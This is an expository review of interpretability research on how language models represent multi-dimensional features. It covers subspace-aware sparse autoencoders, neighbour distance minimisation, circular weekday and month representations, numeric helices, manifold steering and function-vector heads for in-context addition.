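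Suppose a feature takes two numbers to describe, and its activations lie on a circle of radius 1. If only one latent can be active at a time, each direction reconstructs only the points near it. With N evenly spaced directions, the error is at most sin(π/N), so an error of 0.1 takes 32 directions and an error of 0.05 takes 63. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature varies in all d dimensions of its subspace, at distance t from the origin, and at most k < d latents are active for it, an error of ε takes at least

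C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

directions, where C does not depend on ε. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies this bound by 32 if one latent is active and by 2 if three are.

Once k reaches d, a basis of the subspace is enough for reconstruction, but extra directions can still reduce the ℓ₁ penalty. Reconstructing the point (1, 1) from (1, 0) and (0, 1) incurs a penalty of 2λ, while using a third direction, (1, 1)/√2, reduces it to about 1.41λ. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for activations spread evenly over a sphere and a small enough λ, adding any such direction lowers the best achievable loss. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs.

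In their synthetic tests, TopK SAEs split features badly only when too few latents could be active at once. Each activation combined four features. With 64 active latents, the SAE used about 32 latents for each 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension. With 32 active latents, an average of eight per feature, it used 647 for each 16-dimensional feature and explained only 47% of the variance within these features. Four-dimensional features used about eight latents in both cases.

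In Mistral-7B, 12 latents of a published sparse autoencoder (SAE) made the main contributions to the representation of months. That SAE has about 285 active latents per token and was trained with an ℓ₁ penalty, so the penalty is more likely than a shortage of active latents to have caused the representation to be split among them.

### Grouping the directions

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), sorts the directions into groups of r. For each group k, the encoder computes a vector of r numbers, p_k = E_k h. SASA keeps the s vectors with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. Each remaining group adds D_k p_k to the reconstruction, where the columns of D_k are the group's directions. SASA applies no sparsity penalty within an active group, so redundant directions no longer reduce the loss. The version for Mistral-7B has 4,096 groups of eight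 directions, with ten groups active per token.

The researcher chooses r, and a second penalty can then reduce the number of dimensions that each group uses:

λ_dim Σ_k ‖D_k E_k‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. In a synthetic test with groups of ten directions, Dalili and Mahdavi counted how many singular values made up 90% of the squared total. The penalty lowered this count from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features and from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones. A group that still uses four dimensions for a one-dimensional feature is a poor guide to the feature's true size.

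In GPT-2, a classifier given one six-direction SASA group was 86.2% accurate at identifying which weekday, month or other member of a family the text mentioned. Given up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE, it was 68.9% accurate. With 24 directions each, accuracy rose to 94.8% and 86.7%, so the ordinary SAE holds much of the same information but spreads it over more latents. SASA reconstructed the activations slightly less well, and short verbal descriptions predicted the activity of its groups less accurately than that of single latents.

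### Removing months and weekdays

To test whether Mistral-7B uses such a group, Dalili and Mahdavi gave it prompts like "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and measured the total probability of all weekday names as the next word. They did the same with month names. For each concept, they chose the group that best distinguished its names from other tokens, so this step used labels. They then removed the group's eight-dimensional subspace from the layer-8 activation at the weekday or month name in the prompt.

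| Change at the earlier name | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Remove the chosen subspace | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Remove the second-best group's subspace | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Remove the other concept's subspace | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Remove a random subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Subtract a random vector as long as the removed part | 86.2% | 89.7% |

The last row is a better control than the random subspace, because it matches the size of the change.

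Removing the subspace eliminated only slightly more than half of the name's effect, since replacing the name with an unrelated noun lowered the probabilities further, to 5.6% for months and 5.0% for weekdays. The rest of the effect must come from other directions, or from information that earlier layers had already copied to later tokens. Because the test adds up the probabilities of all the names in a family, it doesn't show that the subspace determines which month or weekday the model predicts.

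Adding a group's average vector had the opposite effect. At twice its normal strength, the month vector raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7% in sentences about months, and from 0.6% to 56.8% in sentences that call for a weekday.

### Groups that split or merge features

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel et al., 2026) introduced a similar grouped method for vision models. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested it on synthetic activations made from 128 known features, half straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices. The group that best matched a feature reconstructed that feature's contribution with an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. Clustering the SAE's latents after training raised the SAE's score to at most 0.65.

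Some features were still split across two groups, usually nearly orthogonal ones, even when there were as many groups as features. Each feature fitted into a single group in at least one of ten training runs, so the splits come from training, not from the features themselves. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA's best solution for a single feature uses one group, but training on many features at once may not find such a solution.

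The opposite error also occurred, when up to three one-dimensional features shared a three-dimensional group. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to prevent this by mixing groups of one, two and three dimensions, but all four training schemes failed. They had more success reducing splitting with a rule that stops overlapping groups from being active together, which raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%.

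### Dividing the whole space

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) start from the idea that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a", but either can occur at any position in the text. They suggest that a model stores such features in superposition within one subspace and keeps separate groups orthogonal to each other. A small network trained on two groups of 20 features learned this arrangement in 12 dimensions.

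Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), learns a rotation R of the whole space and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. Within each block, it finds every activation's nearest neighbour and adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n ‖ĥ_n^(s) − ĥ_n*^(s)‖,

where ĥ_n^(s) is the part of activation n in block s, and n* is its nearest neighbour in that block.

To see why this separates variables, suppose that activations have two coordinates, each an independent whole number from 1 to 10. In a sample of 50, almost every activation shares its first coordinate with another, so its nearest-neighbour distance along that axis is zero. After a rotation by 30 degrees, all 100 combinations have different values along each axis, and most activations have no exact match, so their distances are above zero. The distances are smallest when each axis contains one variable.

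Huang and Hahn also relate the objective to total correlation,

Σ_s H(X_s) − H(X₁, …, X_S),

where H is entropy and X_s is the part of the activation in block s. Total correlation is zero when the blocks are independent. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole, and smaller neighbour distances indicate lower entropy within the blocks. The link is heuristic, because entropy estimates use the logarithm of the distance and NDM uses the distance itself.

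For GPT-2 small, NDM starts with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. At intervals during training, it estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) and divides this estimate by the pair's total dimension. It merges the pairs with the highest values above a threshold, continues training, and stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. The best settings gave 11 to 13 subspaces per layer, all with sizes that are multiples of 32.

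### Tests on known circuits and larger models

Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information whose location in GPT-2 small was known from earlier work on the name task and the later-year task. For each piece, they patched each subspace separately and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the effects were. The coefficient is 0 if all effects are equal and close to 1 if a single subspace has the entire effect. In the later-year task, patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 points, and no other subspace lowered it by more than 5.4.

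The coefficient averaged 0.71 for NDM over the five tests, including versions adjusted for each subspace's dimension and variance. It was 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE directions, at most 0.38 for PCA and 0.21 for a random rotation. Without the adjustments, the SAE clusters scored higher than NDM on two of the five tests.

The researchers also chose NDM's settings using these same tests, and the average score ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across 24 combinations of settings. They tuned the SAE clusters the same way, so the comparison is reasonable, but someone without known circuits to tune on should expect a lower score.

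Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B were given prompts that contradict what they learned in training, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", and then asked which prize Planck won. Qwen gave the answer in the prompt about 60% of the time. Replacing both mentions of the name with an invented one makes the learned answer unavailable, while replacing only the first disrupts copying from the prompt.

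Patching a 256-dimensional subspace of Qwen from the first kind of altered prompt made the model give the prompt's answer every time. Patching it from the second kind did not change how often the model gave the learned answer. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the reverse pattern, affecting only copying from the prompt. Gemma also had subspaces that affected mainly one of the two routes. Huang and Hahn caution that these subspaces may carry signals that help route the knowledge, such as whether a name is repeated, rather than the knowledge itself.

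### Reading a subspace from matching inputs

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, interpret an activation z by finding inputs that produce nearly the same one. With f(x) for the activation on input x and D for a distance, they look for the set

{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}.

An activation represents whatever is common to the inputs that produce activations close to it. A trained decoder proposes such inputs, and the original model is then run on them to measure how close their activations are. This excludes wrong proposals, but if the decoder misses some kinds of matching input, the activation will seem to contain more information than it does.

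In a small model that counts letters, inputs with three and four g's had similar activations before an MLP, but afterwards only inputs with three g's did. In the next layer, inputs with three of any letter could have similar activations, so the activation had kept the count but lost most of the information about which letter was counted.

A whole activation combines many facts about the input, and few inputs share them all. Huang and Hahn therefore compared only the projections onto one subspace at a time. They searched about 1.2 million stored activations for those whose projections had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with the projection of a chosen activation. For the word "a" in a passage about licences, four subspaces of GPT-2 small matched different sets of inputs. The inputs matched in the first subspace shared the current word, those in the second shared the previous word ("under"),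 those in the third shared a position near 118, and those in the fourth shared the topic of licences or permission.

Of the 11 subspaces in that layer, five represented the most recent words in slightly different ways. Four others represented repetition, the previous token, position and topic, and the researchers could not explain the remaining two. In one of these, nearly all activations pointed the same way and differed mainly in length, which cosine similarity ignores. A similar subspace in a later layer had the largest effect in one of the name-task tests, so a subspace can matter to the output even if matching inputs do not reveal its meaning.

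### Writing text to match a direction

A search can find only what its texts contain. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, instead trained a language model to write text for any direction v it receives. The model starts as a copy of the one under study. It first learns from pairs of directions and texts, and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

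max_t cos(v, h_t(x)),

where h_t(x) is the original model's activation at token t of the generated text x. Anyone can check a text by running it through the original model.

For activations from layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, a single generated text reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 after subtracting the mean activation. The best of 64 generated texts reached 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the best match in a 10-million-token corpus. A judge using the generated texts picked the concept behind a steering vector from ten options 95.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% using corpus texts.

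However, the texts generated for a given direction tend to resemble one another. Descriptions of SAE features based on these texts covered 38% of the passages that activate the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus texts. For 6.5% of SAE features, none of 64 generated texts activated the feature.

The method handles one direction at a time, so interpreting a subspace would require texts for many directions within it. The reward also compares v with the whole activation. If a subspace normally contains 1% of an activation's squared length, the cosine between the activation and any direction in the subspace is normally at most 0.1, so a text that scores much higher produces an unusual activation. Rewarding a match between projections onto the subspace would avoid this, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested only single directions.

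### Structures that defeat each method

SAEs, grouped or not, fail when a function uses many directions at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses activations with one stable component and random variation spread evenly over many other directions. Suppose the stable component has length 1 and the variation has an average squared length of 1, spread over 100 directions. The variation in each direction is then typically about 0.1. An SAE that ignores values below 0.3 keeps the stable component and loses nearly all of the variation. Groups of eight directions help only if about 13 groups, enough to cover all 100 directions, can be active together.

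NDM doesn't require sparsity, but the distribution of activations must differ between directions. If activations follow a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, all rotations give the same neighbour distances, so the subspaces NDM returns are arbitrary.

Overlapping subspaces are another problem for NDM, because its blocks are always orthogonal. In Huang and Hahn's small networks, the groups of features became less orthogonal when each group was absent 75% of the time. With too few dimensions for four groups, the network stored two of them in superposition. The rare features that suit an SAE are therefore most likely to violate NDM's assumption of orthogonality. NDM also can't isolate anything smaller than its starting blocks, so in GPT-2 a two-dimensional feature would share a block with at least 30 other dimensions.

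*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect orthogonal subspaces, one for each conditionally independent factor behind the text. But two factors that are independent within each kind of text can still be correlated across a mixed corpus, and NDM may then merge their subspaces. Huang and Hahn expected this for a city's country and continent, and chose not to test whether those two had separate subspaces. Grouped SAEs depend less on independence. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests, the average R² was still 0.77 when features tended to occur together.

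## What does the shape of the activations inside a subspace mean?

A subspace limits where activations can lie but doesn't determine how they are arranged within it. The activations for the seven weekdays could form a row, a ring or seven unordered clusters in the same plane, and the projector onto that plane would be the same in each case. The arrangement matters because it affects which operations later layers can perform easily.

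### Why a week suits a circle

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and place day n at

(cos 2πn/7, sin 2πn/7).

Going k days ahead then means rotating the plane by 2πk/7 radians, or about 51.4k degrees, whatever the starting day. Friday, for example, is at 4 × 51.4 = 206 degrees. Five more days add 257 degrees, for a total of 463 degrees, which is the same angle as 103 degrees, Wednesday's position. If the days lay on a line, the sum 4 + 5 = 9 would still have to be reduced modulo 7 to get 2, and no linear map can perform that reduction.

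For a fixed k, the rotation is a linear map. If k also varies, the network has to multiply coordinates, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and this multiplication takes a non-linear step.

### Irreducible features

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) gives a criterion for when a multi-dimensional feature can be described as separate lower-dimensional features. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts. A code with one direction for each breed of dog has parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible, even though each of its points has two coordinates, because in every rotation one coordinate restricts the other to at most two values.

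Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

To find candidates, they clustered the directions of GPT-2's SAEs by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time and scored the results. Weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in the right order, and their clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Mistral-7B also had rings for weekdays and months. They could interpret few other high-scoring clusters, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

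Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the rings, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral-7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it also has the rings. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, they fitted a plane in which the days or months named in the prompts formed a circle. They moved the activation to the position of another day or month and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this had almost the same effect as patching the whole layer. When they tried points at different angles and distances from the circle's centre in Mistral-7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

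The plane therefore encodes the starting day. But the main swap test could succeed with seven well-separated points in any arrangement, and the experiment does not establish that the model adds days by rotation.

### Circular months, ordinary addition

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses a different method. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the mechanism it uses for plain numbers, and later layers convert 14 into February.

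DAS located the starting month and the offset at the last token just before the MLP of layer 18, and the answer just after it. But probes did not reliably find a circle of answer months at that token until layers 22 to 25. Copying the activations in the relevant subspace at layer 18 from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from month questions into addition problems produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never produced a month.

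These swaps also explain many of the model's mistakes. Among the month questions the model got wrong, such as what month is twenty months after October, 63% of the swaps still produced the correct sum (30 in this example). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Layer 18 contains circles with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than periods of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles' radius tenfold to steer answers with them, so other directions probably also carry part of the sum.

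### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already fitted decimal circles to the activations for whole numbers. Their formula combines a line with circles of several periods T:

helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)),

where the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a fitted matrix. The numbers 17 and 27 coincide on the first three circles but are 36 degrees apart on the last. The formula has nine terms, but sin(πa) is zero for every whole number, so the fitted points span at most eight dimensions.

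For the test, they ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on an addition problem after changing its first number. They then replaced the activation at that number with a fitted version of the activation from the original problem and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. Using the whole original activation, without fitting, raised the score by 8.34. The helix fit raised it by 7.21, the first nine principal components by 6.13, and a ninth-degree polynomial by 3.09.

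Principal components did better than the helix on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16). This suggests that number representations have structure beyond the helix, although the helix captures most of what addition uses.

### Counting characters in a line

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends. It must track how many characters the line already has, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

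Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components contained 95% of the variance among the averages, which formed a twisting curve. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so probing alone would have suggested a straight line. They explain the curve as a compromise. Placing 150 distinguishable values on a line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between values, while giving each value its own dimension would be wasteful.

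The curve also helps attention heads compare two counts. If the model stored the current count i and the line width k along one direction, the attention score, an inner product, would be proportional to i × k. It would grow with both numbers and have no peak where they nearly match. Now suppose that each count is an angle on a circle, with θ per character, and that a head rotates the current count forward by ε characters. The score becomes

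cos((k − i − ε)θ),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the "boundary heads" work in a similar way. Their query-key matrices align each count with a slightly larger line width, and a random head in the same layer did not do this. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets together distinguish them.

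Near the end of the model, the activations represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Whether the word fits depends on which number is larger, and a flat boundary separates the two cases. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

Removing the count subspace in an early layer greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the count in one prompt with other values, and editing just the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Some counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. The researchers predicted that inserting this string into ordinary text would mislead the model, and it did disrupt the line-break prediction. The replacements show that the subspace controls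 the count, while the evidence for the rotation comes from the heads' weights and attention.

### When a line is enough

A model can also have a curved representation but use only a linear component of it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers were curved, but swapping the component along a single direction often changed the answer.

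One attention head copies the first number, y₁, to the position of the second, y₂, where the relevant part of the residual stream is

v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂).

Here v₁ and v₂ are nearly orthogonal directions, and f₁ and f₂ are possibly nonlinear functions. Swapping only the part of the residual stream in the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂ worked about as well as swapping the whole residual stream there. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results into one direction that encodes which number is larger.

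The two tasks differ in how the model compares two numbers. A boundary head has to detect a near match through an inner product, and a line is unsuitable for this. In the comparison task, both numbers are already at one position, so a neuron can compare them.

Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient, because the model may have other ways to compute the answer. They found some of the directions with DAS, but the neurons and the attention head provide separate evidence.

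### Steering along a curve

If activations lie on a curve, adding a steering vector moves them off it in a straight line. On the weekday circle, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 radii from the centre. A path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared a curved path with a straight one through the activation space of layer 28 in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions whose answer was a weekday, month, letter or age. To get the curved path, they averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities in the same way. Along the curved activation path, probability moved from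 each answer to the next, while on the straight path it often jumped between distant answers.

The table shows how strongly distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve, and how far steered outputs strayed from that curve (lower is better).

| Answers | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight | Straying, along curve | Straying, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
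| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The steering result partly follows from how the curve is constructed. The curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering along it should produce those answers on the way to Thursday. Both paths also end at the same point, so the choice of path affects only the intermediate states.

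A reverse experiment avoids some of this circularity. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activation curve matched the path of activations they found with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

These experiments examine layer 28, which is late in the computation. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model combines its inputs at layer 18, so the shape at layer 28 shows how the model represents a nearly finished answer.

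*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curved paths when steering a model's predictions towards a distribution with a different mean. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses an autoencoder to learn the activation manifold without labels, but still measures success against an output curve fitted through the averages for known answers.

### When PCA produces the curve

A curve in a PCA plot may reflect nothing more than the order of the data. Suppose that each activation in a long sequence differs from the one before by a step of length one in a completely new direction:

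x_n = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n,

where the e's are mutually orthogonal. No plane has any special role here. Yet if t runs from 0 to 1 along the sequence, the coordinates on the first two principal components are approximately proportional to

cos(πt) and ½ cos(2πt).

Because cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, plotting the first two components against each other gives a parabola. These two components contain about 76% of the variance. The third component is a faster wave, so a three-dimensional plot shows a twisted curve.

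Cyclic data give circles for a similar reason. If the similarity between two weekdays depends only on how many days separate them, the principal components are sine and cosine waves. When neighbouring days are the most similar, the first two components are usually the slowest sine and cosine, and plotting the days on them gives a circle. Gurnee and colleagues use this construction to explain the ripples in their counting curve. A weekday circle may therefore mean only that the model represents neighbouring days similarly.

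Some controls detect this problem better than others. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix fitted to numbers in random order had no causal effect, but shuffling destroys any smooth pattern, not just a helix. Their polynomial is a more useful comparison because it is also smooth and did much worse than the helix. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear map can slide the counting curve along itself, which is not true of most smooth curves, and the boundary heads apply such a map.

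### One curved feature or several straight ones?

Gurnee and colleagues also describe the counting curve using ten features from a dictionary similar to an SAE's. Each feature responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges overlap, so two features are usually active at once, and combining their directions closely reproduces the curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as equivalent, apart from reconstruction error. The curve explains the rotation more simply, but they needed the features to find the curve. Their first attempt used only probes and patching, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

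*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a geometric test for separating the linear and curved parts of an activation. The tangent space at a point contains the directions in which one can move while staying on the manifold, to a first approximation. If a linear feature contributes z·a to the activation, changing its strength z moves the activation along a, so this contribution lies in the tangent space. On a circle centred at zero, the tangent is perpendicular to the point itself. At (0.6, 0.8), for example, the tangent runs along (−0.8, 0.6), and the inner product of the two is zero. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space therefore keeps the linear part and leaves the circular part in the remainder, called the normal part.

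The manifold is unknown, so Mackey and colleagues had to estimate the tangent space. They took small differences between neighbouring token embeddings and used the network's derivatives to calculate how these differences would change the activation. They also tried PCA on each activation's nearest neighbours, which was less accurate.

They tested the method on a small network with 16-dimensional activations, trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a separate list of eight numbers, most of them zero. The network represented the addition inputs on two circles. Four dimensions contained 99.5% of the variance from the addition task, and eight contained 99.7% of the variance from the list. When they kept only the tangent part of the activations, the network still reproduced the list almost perfectly, but its accuracy on addition fell to chance. Keeping only the normal part preserved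 addition but badly damaged the network's reproduction of the list.

This case was favourable because the two tasks needed 12 of the 16 dimensions, so nothing had to be in superposition, and the circles were nearly perfect. The weekday rings that Engels and colleagues found are closer to cones, because their radius varies with the strength of the feature. If the tip of a cone is at zero, the tangent plane at each point contains the line from zero to that point, which is the activation vector. The test would then classify the ring as linear. Mackey and colleagues acknowledge that the projection is a heuristic and can miss some curved features.

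Results on language models were mixed. Mackey and colleagues applied the J-lens, which translates activations into tokens, to each part separately. In Qwen2.5-7B, the tangent part gave better readings than the full activation on five of six sets of prompts and matched it on the sixth. For intermediate results in arithmetic, the normal part gave better readings in OLMo-2-7B, while in Llama-3.2-3B each part alone gave worse readings than the full activation. The researchers take this as a sign that arithmetic in some models depends on curved features.

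### Shapes predicted in advance

A theory that predicts a shape before anyone looks at the activations is harder to explain away as a product of PCA. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, derived such predictions for text generated by a hidden Markov model. This is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer needs a probability for each hidden state, called a belief. After token x, the belief η (a row vector) becomes

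η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where entry (i, j) of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j, and 1 is a column of ones.

One example process repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who has seen no output gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. After a 1, the random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. After a second 1, the observer is certain that the fixed 0 is next.

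With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. With four states the shape is a tetrahedron, and the general term is a simplex. For the Mess3 process, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and used linear regression to predict the beliefs from its 64-dimensional final activations. The predictions reproduced the fractal in two dimensions. In one version, they fitted the regression on 20% of the data, and its predictions still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, all the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

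In a second process, different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The transformer represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its representations correlated much more strongly with distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) than with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). However, the regression had to combine activations from all layers to recover these beliefs. As with any probe, its success does not show that the model uses them.

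*Transformers learn factored representations* extends the theory to several hidden processes running at once. Five independent three-state processes have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief about them varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. In a transformer trained on such data, 11 dimensions were enough to capture 95% of the variance in the activations. When added noise made separate beliefs inaccurate, models still used roughly ten dimensions early in training, then expanded to more if the noise was strong.

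For ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for simplices in Gemma-2-9B by clustering SAE directions, and selected 13 candidates. A group of latents can fill a triangle without representing a belief, because each latent covers a different region, so Levinson tested whether position in the simplex predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did. Five candidates passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three randomly formed groups did.

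Only one of the five groups also did well when Levinson steered the model towards particular corners. Its corners seemed to correspond to the first, second and third grammatical person. It scored 0.42 in the steering test, compared with 0.36 for the best random group. It had passed the prediction test only near the corners, where a mixture of beliefs matters least. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

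## How do subspaces explain addition learned from examples?

A language model can often infer a rule from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "12→39#40→67#5→32#71→", it should output 98, although the prompt never states the rule, which is to add 27. The model's weights don't change while it processes the prompt, so the inferred 27 must be represented somewhere in its activations.

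In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the number being added, k, in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each prompt gave five examples of the form x → x + k and then a query, with x between 1 and 100 and k between 1 and 30. The model answered 87% of the prompts correctly. These tasks draw on the same inputs and differ only in k. In most earlier studies of in-context learning, the inputs also changed from task to task, so a difference in activations could reflect the kind of word in the prompt instead of the rule.

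### Function vectors

The search relies on a 2024 finding by Todd and colleagues. They summed the outputs of a small set of attention heads on prompts for one task. When they added this sum, called a function vector, to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt, the model performed the task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that task vectors, a related idea, come directly from the residual stream instead of from selected heads.

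Let h_k be head h's average output at the last token of 100 prompts whose examples all add k. The function vector for a chosen set of heads is the sum of their h_k. Hu and colleagues took a prompt without examples, such as "71→", and added this vector to the last token's activation a third of the way through the network. If the vector encodes k, the model should answer 71 + k. They measured the vector's sufficiency by the share of correct answers, averaged over all k.

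### From 1,024 heads to three

Todd and colleagues selected heads by patching them and ranking them by their average effect on the answer. For the addition task, the top 33 heads in this ranking gave a function vector with an accuracy of only 31%. Hu and colleagues instead chose all the heads at once. They gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a coefficient c_h between 0 and 1 and minimised

average of ℓ(x, x + k; Σ c_h h_k) + 0.05 Σ c_h,

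where ℓ is the cross-entropy of the correct answer after adding the weighted sum to the prompt "x→". The second term pushes coefficients towards zero. After training, 33 heads had coefficients above 0.2, and all the others were below 0.01. Adding up the outputs of these 33 heads without any weights gave an accuracy of 85%. The training used only 25 of the 30 values of k. On the other five, the weighted sum reached 87%, and the model reached 92% when it saw examples.

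Because the coefficients cannot be negative, this search leaves out heads that work against the right answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found such "cancellers" among the candidate function-vector heads of three Pythia models, and removing them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Other heads may represent a task in a different form. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies a group of "lexical task heads" that hardly overlaps with the top 20 function-vector heads. The 33 heads are therefore enough to transfer k, but they are not a full list of the heads involved.

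Hu and colleagues suspected that many of the 33 heads only make the model produce a number. To find which heads carry k, they replaced h_k for some heads with its average over all 30 values of k. This keeps what the prompts have in common and removes the information about k.

| Heads whose output still depends on k | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 33 | 85% |
| The 11 in layers 13 and 15 | 83% |
| The best three | 79% |
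| The best two | 61% |
| The best one | 21% |
| The 22 outside layers 13 and 15 | 5% |

Two of the three best heads are in layer 15 and one is in layer 13. Each contains k by itself, but at its normal strength a single head has too little influence on the answer. When Hu and colleagues multiplied the best head's output by six, that head alone reached 85%. The other two reached 83% and 66% when their outputs were multiplied by five. No other head in those layers exceeded 19% at any scale.

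The 79% also depends on the 30 other heads, which still contribute their averages, and on the later layers, which combine k with the query.

These tests all used prompts without examples. To see whether the three heads are necessary when the model reads ordinary five-example prompts, Hu and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages on such prompts. Accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. As a control, they did the same to 20 random sets of three from the other 30 heads, and accuracy almost always stayed at 86% or more.

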